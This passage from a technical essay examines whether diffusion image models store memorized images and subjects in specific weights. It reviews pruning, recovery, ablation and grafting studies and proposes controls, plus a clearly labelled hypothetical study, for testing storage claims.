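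The result for template memorization was similar but weaker. Kowalczuk and colleagues scored the foreground and background separately, following *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Di, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Foreground copies rose from 0% to 35% after NeMo and from 0% to 24% after Wanda, compared with 7% for images the model had never memorized. Di and colleagues had already found that pruned models can still copy foregrounds when given ordinary captions, without optimized embeddings.

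### Telling recovery from new learning

Optimizing the embedding might put the picture into the embedding instead of finding it in the model, much as Textual Inversion teaches a frozen model a subject. The full embedding has 59,136 numbers, more than three times as many as the compressed image. With 1,000 optimization steps, Kowalczuk and colleagues made the unpruned model reproduce all 100 ordinary photographs they tried, none of which it had memorized. So an embedding that produces a picture is not, by itself, evidence that the model stored that picture.

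They needed a learnability baseline, which measures how easily the same procedure produces images that the model never memorized. The table shows the share of images reproduced after different numbers of steps:

| Steps | Memorized images, after NeMo | Memorized images, after Wanda | Never memorized, unpruned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 | 79% | 18% | 0% |
| 25 | 94% | 49% | 0% |
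| 50 | 99% | 73% | 2% |
| 100 | 100% | 86% | 8% |
| 150 | 99% | 91% | 25% |

(The paper gives the Wanda result at 50 steps as both 72% and 73%.) Reliably copying images the model had never memorized took about 500 steps, and copying pictures it had drawn from ordinary captions took about 200. Memorized images therefore came back faster than even other pictures the model could draw.

The argument depends on the limit of 50 steps. Suppose that an image still in the model would always come back within 50 steps, while an image not in the model has a 2% chance of doing so. Recovery then multiplies the odds that the model still holds the image by $1/0.02 = 50$. After 150 steps, the chance for an image not in the model is 25%, so the factor is only 4. With 1,000 steps, the factor would be close to 1, and recovery would provide almost no evidence that the model still holds the image.

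Two further tests support interpreting these results as recovery. When Kowalczuk and colleagues started from random embeddings instead of the original captions, they still recovered 99% of the images after NeMo and 78% after Wanda within 50 steps, so the result did not depend on information left in the caption's embedding. They also limited the embeddings' overall length to the smallest value they could get from real text. Memorized images still came back within 50 steps, but other images now took 10,000.

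One weakness of the baseline is that Kowalczuk and colleagues measured it on the unpruned model, although pruning would more likely slow new learning than speed it up. Another is that the ordinary photographs may be harder to reproduce than the memorized images, which include carpet samples and podcast covers.

Fast recovery also does not prove that the whole image survived. After Wanda pruning, the recovered images had a typical similarity of 0.76 to the training images, compared with 0.90 before pruning. Pruning may have removed some of the detail, and the embedding may have supplied some of the recovered content. Both explanations are much less plausible for NeMo, where most images returned after one step.

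### The evidence on location

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorization is not local. They found 100 embeddings that each made the model reproduce the same image. These embeddings were scattered even more widely than the random ones the search started from. Because many different inputs could still lead to one storage location, they also looked inside the network.

They compared the activations from these 100 triggers with those from 100 captions of different memorized images. In the value layers that NeMo prunes, the activations differed about as much among triggers for one image as among captions for different images. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a value layer multiplies the text embedding by a fixed matrix. Embeddings that are far apart will usually give different values, regardless of which image they produce.

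The feed-forward layers are more informative because they process the image features. In these layers, triggers for the same image produced somewhat smaller differences than triggers for different images, but the differences were still substantial. In some other layers that work directly on the image, the differences were clearly larger across images, especially deeper in the network. Triggers for the same image may lead to partly similar internal states on the image side, even though they start far apart. All these measurements come from the first denoising step, and the 100 triggers belong to a single image.

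Kowalczuk and colleagues also ran both pruning methods on each trigger and compared the weights they selected. If $A$ and $B$ are the selections for two triggers, their agreement in a layer is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 1 for identical selections and 0 for selections with nothing in common. For Wanda, the average was below 0.6 in most layers, so the selected weights varied considerably with the trigger. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer but above 0.8 in the others, which looks like good evidence for a fixed location.

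They discount NeMo's high agreement because they counted two empty selections as perfect agreement, and NeMo selected no weights in layers two, six and seven. The same rule can raise the average in layers where NeMo rarely selected weights. If both selections are empty in nine comparisons out of ten and the tenth pair has nothing in common, the average is still 0.9. NeMo placed most of its selected weights in the first layer, where agreement was lowest.

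The comparison with other images is stronger evidence against a fixed location. For both methods, selections for two triggers of the same image agreed about as much as selections for two different images. Even an agreement of 0.4 would be far above the 0.005 expected from two random selections of 1%, so the methods tend to select the same weights repeatedly, but those weights are not specific to one image.

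The two methods also selected different layers, partly because NeMo searches only value layers and Wanda only feed-forward layers. NeMo found weights in only four of its seven layers, while Wanda found them at every depth. Deleting either set of weights still stopped most copying from the original captions. If producing a copy takes several steps in sequence, disrupting the sequence at either place will stop it, wherever the details of the picture are stored.

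### Removing more of the model

Pruning more weights prevented most of the recovery. When Kowalczuk and colleagues used Wanda to remove 10% instead of 1% of the weights in the layers it searches, only 1% of the images came back. But picture quality fell sharply, and the FID rose from 14.44 to 37.34. Pictures generated from paraphrases of the memorized captions also followed the text less well. The pruned weights may have held parts of the images, or the damage may have made any precise picture harder to produce. Removing a random 10% of the weights in the same layers would help distinguish these explanations.

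One result suggests that the choice of weights matters. When Wanda selected weights separately for each image, 46% of the images reappeared, compared with nearly three quarters when it made one selection from all 500 captions. A search specific to one image may therefore find weights that hold some of the information needed to produce it.

Kowalczuk and colleagues' own removal method fine-tunes all the weights so that the triggers produce similar but different pictures. Afterwards, optimized embeddings brought back only 2% of the images, whereas images were still recoverable after fine-tuning with LoRA. They conclude that removal has to work on the whole model. This inference has the same weakness as the one from a successful sparse edit, because changing all the weights may work well even if the picture was stored in only some of them. The removal was also less complete than the 2% suggests,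 since 29% of the images came back when the search started from random embeddings and ran for 100 steps.

### From memorized images to subjects

The model could still store memorized images locally even though two pruning methods failed. Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that layers these methods do not search, such as self-attention and convolutional layers, may show signs of locality. Hintersdorf and colleagues found that switching off convolutional neurons did not stop the copying, but they tested only one way of choosing neurons. If an image comes back quickly after pruning, most of its details are probably in the remaining weights, which could still be concentrated in one part of the network.

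The evidence also comes from old models. Kowalczuk and colleagues repeated the test on Stable Diffusion 2.0 with 32 memorized images. Optimized embeddings raised the share of images reproduced from 6% to 100% after NeMo and from 0% to 53% after Wanda. No comparable list of memorized images exists for newer models, whose developers removed more duplicates from the training data. The list for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is itself uneven. Kim and No note that its compiler labelled only 86 of the 500 captions as exact matches, and that some captions produce copies only from certain starting noise. Di and colleagues found that one caption can produce copies of up to 17 different training images.

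A memorized image also differs from a subject. To reproduce one photograph of a dog, a model needs only the dog's appearance from one angle, in one light and against one background, but to depict the dog as a subject, it has to draw it in poses and places that no training picture showed. A model could store a few heavily duplicated photographs differently from its knowledge of a character like Snoopy, which is drawn from many different pictures.

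## The controls and comparisons a storage claim would need

Training other sites can show whether the chosen site was necessary for a successful edit and whether it was the best choice, the two questions that *Does Localization Inform Editing?* raised. To support a claim that a site stores subjects, a study must also test the base model on subjects it can already draw. No published study of an image generator seems to combine all these tests, but a single study could, since most of them exist in some form.

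### Fixing the claim, the site and the prediction

Before editing anything, the experimenter should write down a claim specific enough for a result to contradict. The claim that the model keeps subjects in its attention layers is too vague. The claim should specify the parameters, the kind of subject and the kind of information. One example is that the cross-attention value matrices of four named blocks in a particular diffusion transformer hold the details that distinguish one cartoon character from another.

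A vague storage claim can also be true of different layers depending on the prompt. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, generated people with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from prompts such as "a photo of a person", which leave gender open. They trained simple classifiers to predict the gender of the person in the finished picture from each layer's activations. The classifiers did better after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, which carry the prompt. The layers that matter for a person's appearance may therefore depend on whether the prompt specifies it. Even for this one attribute, successful steering did not identify a single location. Steering a few self-attention layers lowered a measure of gender imbalance from 0.564 to 0.087, but an existing method that steers the middle of the U-Net lowered it to 0.046.

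The prediction should include numbers. For example, it could state that ablating the site (removing or replacing what it contributes) will lower recognition of known characters by at least 20 percentage points more than recognition of famous landmarks, and that fewer than one in 20 matched random sites will show the same effect when ablated. The experimenter should also choose the site by a method such as causal tracing, rather than by trying edits, and should use different characters for the test. Otherwise some findings will be due to chance. Testing all 28 blocks of a model at the 5% significance level would produce an average of 1.4 false positives even if no block matters.

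Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed how misleading an unplanned search can be. They simulated an early computer chip with 3,510 transistors, removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need, so it would be a mistake to call one of them the Donkey Kong transistor.

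Jonas and Kording recommend trying such methods on systems whose workings are already known. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* also notes the lack of benchmarks in which the true location is known. The study should therefore include a positive control. The experimenter trains a copy of the model on many pictures of invented characters, allowing only a known set of weights to change, and then checks whether the tests below can find that set. If they can't, a negative result for the real site is only weak evidence that the model doesn't store subjects there.

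### Choosing subjects

The study needs known subjects, which the base model can draw from their names, and new ones, which it cannot. Two existing collections of prompts would help with the known subjects. The one in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* includes 31 copyrighted characters, 30 celebrities and 20 landmarks. The other, by Jiang and colleagues, covers 1,467 entities in ten categories. Both pair each prompt with a neutral version, such as "the Batman walking in a snowy forest" and "a person walking in a snowy forest", so that an experimenter can remove the subject and keep the scene. Not every entry is a subject in the sense needed here, since some, such as "a black panther", name a kind of animal rather than an individual.

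A storage claim needs results for each subject as well as the average. In PixArt-α, withholding the artist's name from six to eight of the 28 blocks was typically enough to remove Picasso's style, while Van Gogh's took about 12. A site of fixed size could therefore be large enough for one subject and too small for another. Averages can also suggest a link between localization and editing that disappears when researchers compare the two fact by fact, as happened with GPT-J.

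To generalize, the study needs perhaps 20 new subjects and at least as many known ones, because even a thousand pictures of one dog are evidence about only that dog. Known and new subjects will still differ in more than familiarity, because the model learned a known subject such as Snoopy from a great many pictures and will learn the new dog from about four.

### Teaching the new subjects at other sites

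The simplest comparison is with matched random sites. The experimenter draws, say, 20 sites with the same number and type of parameters as the tested site, and teaches the same subjects at each. If the random sites work equally well, the tested site is not special. If the tested site were no better than a random one, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of beating all 20. With 99 random sites, the chance would be 1%. Beating them all would rule out the explanation that any site of this size would do, but the tested site might still succeed because it has more leverage, as the normalization parameters had in Frankle and colleagues' random networks. A second set of controls, matched for the size of their initial gradients, would help to separate leverage from storage.

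The vector for V* should stay fixed in all these runs, since training that vector alone can teach a rough likeness. Likeness should be measured against photographs left out of training.

The comparison should also use the best edit each site can support, because a weak editing method can make one site look special, as Wang and Veitch found with truthfulness. Each site should get the same number of parameters, training steps and attempts at finding a good learning rate, so that no site fails only because the settings suited it badly. The experimenter should then compare whole curves of likeness against text alignment. Equal steps can still disadvantage a site whose weights have to move far, so a second comparison should let every site train until it stops improving. Even then, a site may fail only because training missed a solution that exists.

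The experiment would take a manageable amount of compute. Suppose the experimenter tunes the learning rate for each of 21 sites by trying six values on five subjects, then tests each site on 20 other subjects with three random seeds per subject. That makes 90 runs per site and 1,890 in total. At five minutes per run, about what DreamBooth takes, training would need roughly 160 hours on one GPU.

Repeating the training with different seeds shows how much the results vary when only the random noise in training changes. Another set of seeds should vary the noise the model starts from when it generates pictures. Repetition reduces the risk of being misled by a lucky run, but it does not remove a bias that every run shares, such as a score that rewards copying.

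A storage claim also needs a test of the complement, in which the experimenter freezes the site under test and trains all the other parameters. If the model learns the dog just as well, it can learn a new subject without changing the site. But the model still uses the frozen site to draw every picture, so this result doesn't show that the site has no normal role or that it holds nothing about Snoopy. If this training fails, the site may hold something essential, or it may be the only way for the new word to influence the picture. Because the complement is usually much larger than the site, a fair comparison is the same experiment with one of the random sites frozen instead.

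### Damaging the site in the base model

The experimenter tests the site's normal role by ablating it in the base model. Different ablation methods can give different answers. Zero ablation sets the site's output to zero, mean ablation replaces the output with its average, and resample ablation replaces it with the site's output for another prompt.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. Let $a$ be an activation for the prompt of interest and $a'$ the activation for a matched prompt. The intervention replaces $a$ with

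$$a_k = a + k\,(a' - a)$$

so that $k = 0$ leaves the model alone and $k = 1$ swaps in the value for the matched prompt. If $a = 6$ for "Snoopy on a beach" and $a' = 4$ for "a dog on a beach", setting the activation to zero corresponds to $k = 3$. It therefore goes three times as far as the swap, to a value that the network may never produce by itself. Any damage could come from that unnatural value instead of from the loss of Snoopy.

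A better experiment raises $k$ gradually from 0 to 1. In four language models judging whether statements were true, Ahmad and colleagues found that later components responded almost linearly over this range. Lines fitted at three values of $k$ predicted the responses at two others with a typical error of 9% of the response's range. Nobody seems to have tested whether image generators behave the same way, but raising $k$ gradually would still show whether Snoopy fades before the rest of the picture.

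Swapping a site's activations also removes what earlier layers contributed to them. The experimenter should therefore intervene on the site's weights too, for example by shuffling them within each matrix, and do the same at the matched random sites.

After each intervention, the study has to measure three things: known subjects, unrelated content and general picture quality. Let $K_0$ and $K_S$ be the recognition rates for known characters before and after ablating site $S$, and $U_0$ and $U_S$ the rates for unrelated content. The selective damage is then

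$$(K_0 - K_S) - (U_0 - U_S)$$

This subtraction is necessary because general damage can be mistaken for evidence that a site has a specific role. Scrambling the network's last layer would make Snoopy unrecognizable, but it would do the same to everything else. Identity may also be more fragile than other content, since slight blurring can make a face unrecognizable while a beach still looks like a beach. The unrelated task should therefore be equally hard. If the character task is to pick the right character out of four, the unrelated task could be to pick the right landmark out of four similar ones. The experimenter can also damage random sites until overall quality has fallen by the same amount, and check whether the characters become as hard to recognize.

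Selective damage would be good evidence that the site normally helps generate Snoopy, but the site might only connect his name to details held elsewhere. To test this, the experimenter can keep the ablation in place and search for a new word vector that brings Snoopy back. A limit on the number of search steps, like the 50 Kowalczuk and colleagues used, would help distinguish recovery from new learning. If Snoopy returns quickly, the ablation probably broke the connection and left most of the details intact.

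### When redundancy hides a role

An ablation can also have little effect on known subjects even though the site normally helps to draw them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers from a language model with seven billion parameters while it recalled facts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer and made up for part of the loss, even though the model's training had never involved switching off layers at random. They used resample ablation with activations from 15 other prompts. The effect varied greatly between replacements, so a single replacement would have been unreliable.

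Ahmad and colleagues explain such compensation differently. In their experiments, many later components were already opposing the signal before any ablation, and removing the signal also removed the opposition. Of the 81 later components they tested, 52 opposed the signal in this way and 16 reinforced it. Suppose one site adds 10 points to a picture's likeness to Snoopy, and a later site subtracts 4 in response. Removing the first site removes both effects, so the likeness falls by only 6 points, although the site contributed 10.

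If two sites can each do the job alone, removing either one may have no effect, so a storage claim also needs tests that ablate sites together. A model with 28 blocks has 378 pairs, few enough to test them all, but larger groups soon become too numerous. If removing two sites together does much more selective damage than the sum of their separate effects, each can probably compensate for the loss of the other. A site that has no effect alone or in any pair may still belong to a larger redundant group, so these tests can make a hidden role unlikely but cannot rule it out.

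### Double dissociation between two sites

Neuroscientists often look for a double dissociation. As *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* describes it, damage to one brain area impairs one function but not another, and damage to a second area does the reverse. The standard example is damage to Broca's area, which impairs speaking, and damage to Wernicke's area, which impairs understanding speech. In an image generator, ablating site $S$ might impair images of known characters but not landmarks, while ablating site $T$ impairs images of landmarks but not characters.

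This would rule out the explanation that characters are more fragile, because if they were, they should also degrade more when $T$ is missing. General damage would also be an unlikely explanation, because removing either site leaves one ability nearly intact.

It would not prove that the model keeps characters in $S$ and landmarks in $T$. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained one network to form the past tenses of English verbs, both regular ones and exceptions. They then trained it again with two different impairments:

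| Impairment during training | Regular verbs correct | Exceptions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections missing | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending hidden 60% of the time | 38% | 97% |

A single network handled both kinds of verb, even though the results look like evidence for separate systems. These impairments were present from the start of training, unlike those caused by an ablation. But McClelland and Lupyan describe a 1995 model by the psychologist David Plaut in which damage after training had a similar effect. Damaging one set of connections mainly impaired abstract words, and damaging another mainly impaired concrete words. Concrete words relied more on the second set because they had more features that it commonly used, but neither set was a separate store for one kind of word.

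A double dissociation may not reveal a system's separate parts even when the system has them. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* draws this conclusion from systematic damage to a simple electrical system. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and attributes them to the extremes of ordinary random variation. An experimenter who damages a network hundreds of times and reports the two most opposite cases will probably find a double dissociation. The study should therefore name both sites in advance and repeat the test on new subjects.

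The absence of a double dissociation is also hard to interpret. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks trained on 11 simple tasks. In one type of network, they ablated the units that seemed most specialized for each of two unrelated tasks. An index of double dissociation that also accounts for collateral damage was 0.00. When they removed directions that spanned many units, the index rose to as much as 0.47. The network kept the tasks partly separate, but not in separate units. Subjects in an image generator could be separable in the same way even if no set of weights or layers is specific to any one of them.

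### Mediation analysis before and after the edit

Causal mediation analysis should test the same site in the base model and the edited one. For a subject the base model already knows, such as Snoopy, the experimenter replaces the site's activations with those from a neutral prompt and measures how much less the picture resembles Snoopy. The score should measure likeness to reference pictures rather than the match with a caption. For the new dog that the edit taught, the base model provides only a noise baseline, because it cannot draw that dog.

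If the site strongly mediates Snoopy both before and after the edit, it probably has a normal role that the edit left intact. If it hardly mediates any known subject before the edit but strongly mediates the new dog afterwards, the edit has probably given it a new role, as with the dormant pathways Makelov and colleagues described. If its effect on Snoopy changes, the edit has interfered with how the model draws him.

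When training changed only this site, a strong effect for the new dog is almost guaranteed, because everything the edit adds comes from there. The run that trained the weights outside the site is more informative. The site's own weights never changed in that run, so they cannot hold anything learned from the user's photographs. If the site still strongly mediates the new dog, it must be passing on information about the dog that is stored in other weights, and it could be doing the same for Snoopy.

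### Moving weights into another copy

A further way to locate learned information is to move weights between models. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, call this grafting. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model, on text classification tasks and then copied a small selection of the fine-tuned weights into the original model:

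$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{tuned}} + (1-\gamma) \odot \theta$$

The mask $\gamma$ is 1 for each weight taken from the fine-tuned model and 0 for every other weight, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Grafted models that took at most 0.01% of their weights (fewer than 8,500) from the fine-tuned model recovered at least 95% of its accuracy. The graft scored 92.4% on film reviews, against 92.3% for full fine-tuning, and 84.7% on matching questions with answers, against 88.0%. Grafts of the same size did much worse when they used randomly selected weights or the weights that had changed most.

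Copying the trained weights at one site into a fresh base model is an informative test only if training could change the whole model. If training could change only that site, the copy recreates the edited model, $\theta + \delta_S$, so it will generate the subject whenever the edited model does.

Panigrahi and colleagues also found strong evidence that a site can be sufficient for learning a task without being where ordinary fine-tuning puts the skill. Training only the biases gave 87.8% on the question task, about as good as training everything, but grafting only the biases from a fully trained model worked poorly. After fine-tuning on a single task with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, no sparse graft worked well, even though the models were about as accurate as those that did allow one. Adding a penalty on changes to the weights made sparse grafts work again. The location of a newly learned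 skill therefore depends partly on how the model was trained. Panigrahi and colleagues also found each mask by searching for weights that performed the task well, so, as with Cones, the selection itself may carry some of the information.

A transplant can also work only because of what surrounds it. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) taught language models a thousand invented film casts, then swapped in the fine-tuned weights only while the models processed certain words. Using those weights for an actor's name and the last word of the prompt recovered nearly all of the new knowledge, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. In some cases either position was enough alone, another example of redundancy. The results were similar whether the actors were real or invented, so where the new facts took effect did not seem to depend on what the models already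 knew about the actors.

When Nief and colleagues grafted separate components, weights in the last layers that had learned a particular film's cast could supply the answer only when combined with attention weights that had learned the general form of the task. Similarly, a transplanted site might hold a compact code for a dog's markings that the recipient's other layers must turn into fur. A transplant may fail because the recipient lacks layers that can do this, and a successful transplant doesn't show that the site holds everything needed to draw the dog.

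A sharper test would swap site $S$ between two copies of the base model. The experimenter first trains all the weights of each copy on a large mixture of ordinary pictures and many pictures of an invented character. The character has the same name in both copies, but a spotted coat in one and a striped coat in the other. The experimenter then exchanges only site $S$. If each coat moves with the site, the site holds details that distinguish the two characters. If each coat stays with the rest of the network, those details are mostly elsewhere. If the result resembles neither character, the coat probably depends on both parts together. This experiment should accompany the tests on Snoopy rather than replace them, because ordinary training could have put characters from the original training data in a different place.

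### A hypothetical study of five sites

The numbers in this example are invented. Five sites, A to E, have the same number of parameters. The experimenter trains each site separately on 20 new dogs, then ablates each one in a fresh copy of the base model. Likeness is a DINO score, and ordinary dogs from the base model would score 0.45. Judges try to pick the right character or landmark out of four similar ones.

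| Site | Likeness of new dogs after training the site | Characters recognized after ablation | Landmarks recognized after ablation | FID after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.45 | 90% | 90% | 15.0 |
| A | 0.65 | 88% | 89% | 15.3 |
| B | 0.64 | 52% | 87% | 15.8 |
| C | 0.66 | 50% | 51% | 38.0 |
| D | 0.65 | 90% | 90% | 15.0 |
| E | 0.64 | 87% | 88% | 15.4 |

Repeated runs at the same site differ by about 0.02, so the model learns the dogs about equally well at all five sites. A researcher who had tried only site D would have found a personalization method that works and could have concluded that the model stores its subjects there, even though ablating D changes nothing.

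Damage at site B is mostly specific to characters, although sites B and C both seem important when only characters are tested. At B, recognition falls by 38 points for characters and 3 for landmarks, so the selective damage is 35 points. At C, it falls by 40 and 39 points, so the selective damage is 1 point, and the FID shows that the pictures are generally poor.

Suppose the experimenter had thought beforehand that exactly one of the five sites had a special role in drawing known characters, and that each site was equally likely to have it. Every site passed the teaching test, so those scores leave B's chance at one in five. Suppose also that a site with the role would show this much selective damage 80% of the time, and a site without it 5% of the time. The experimenter could estimate the second rate from matched random sites. The damage at B then raises the odds that B has the role by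 a factor of 16, from 1:4 to 4:1, which is a probability of 80%.

The assumption of exactly one such site could still be wrong. Ablating A and E separately lowers recognition of characters by 2 and 3 points, but ablating them together lowers it by 35 points, to 55%, and lowers recognition of landmarks to 86%. A and E therefore also have a role, which the single ablations had hidden. The experimenter also hasn't found a site whose ablation harms recognition of landmarks and spares characters, so the results show only a single dissociation. The recovery and swap tests would be needed to determine whether B holds the characters' details or merely passes on their names.

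### The strongest claim for each pattern of results

The table assumes that the experimenter fixed the site in advance and that the results hold across seeds and subjects.

| Pattern of results | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Training only $S$ teaches new subjects | $S$ is sufficient for teaching with this procedure |
| $S$ teaches better than matched random sites, with the best edit at each | $S$ is an unusually good place to teach, possibly because of its leverage |
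| Training the complement works equally well with $S$ frozen | Changing $S$ is not necessary for teaching |
| Ablating $S$ harms known subjects and everything else | The model needs $S$ to draw in general |
| Ablating $S$ harms known subjects much more than equally difficult content | $S$ has a normal role in drawing known subjects |
| Ablating $S$ has no effect alone but does selective damage together with another site | $S$ has a role that the other site can largely take over |
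| $S$ and $T$ show a double dissociation | The two kinds of content depend on $S$ and $T$ to different degrees |
| $S$ mediates no known subject before the edit but mediates the new one afterwards | The edit gave $S$ a new role |
| After training of the whole model, grafting $S$ into the base model reproduces the new subject | The change in $S$ is enough, given the rest of the base model |
| Ablation is selective, but known subjects return quickly with a new word vector | $S$ helps to connect names with details that are mostly elsewhere |
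| Ablation is selective, known subjects do not return quickly, and details move with $S$ in the swap | $S$ stores at least some of the details that distinguish the tested subjects, in a form that the rest of the network can use |
| The tests find planted subjects, but ablating $S$ does no selective damage alone or in pairs, and details stay with the complement in the swap | $S$ probably does not store the details of the tested subjects |
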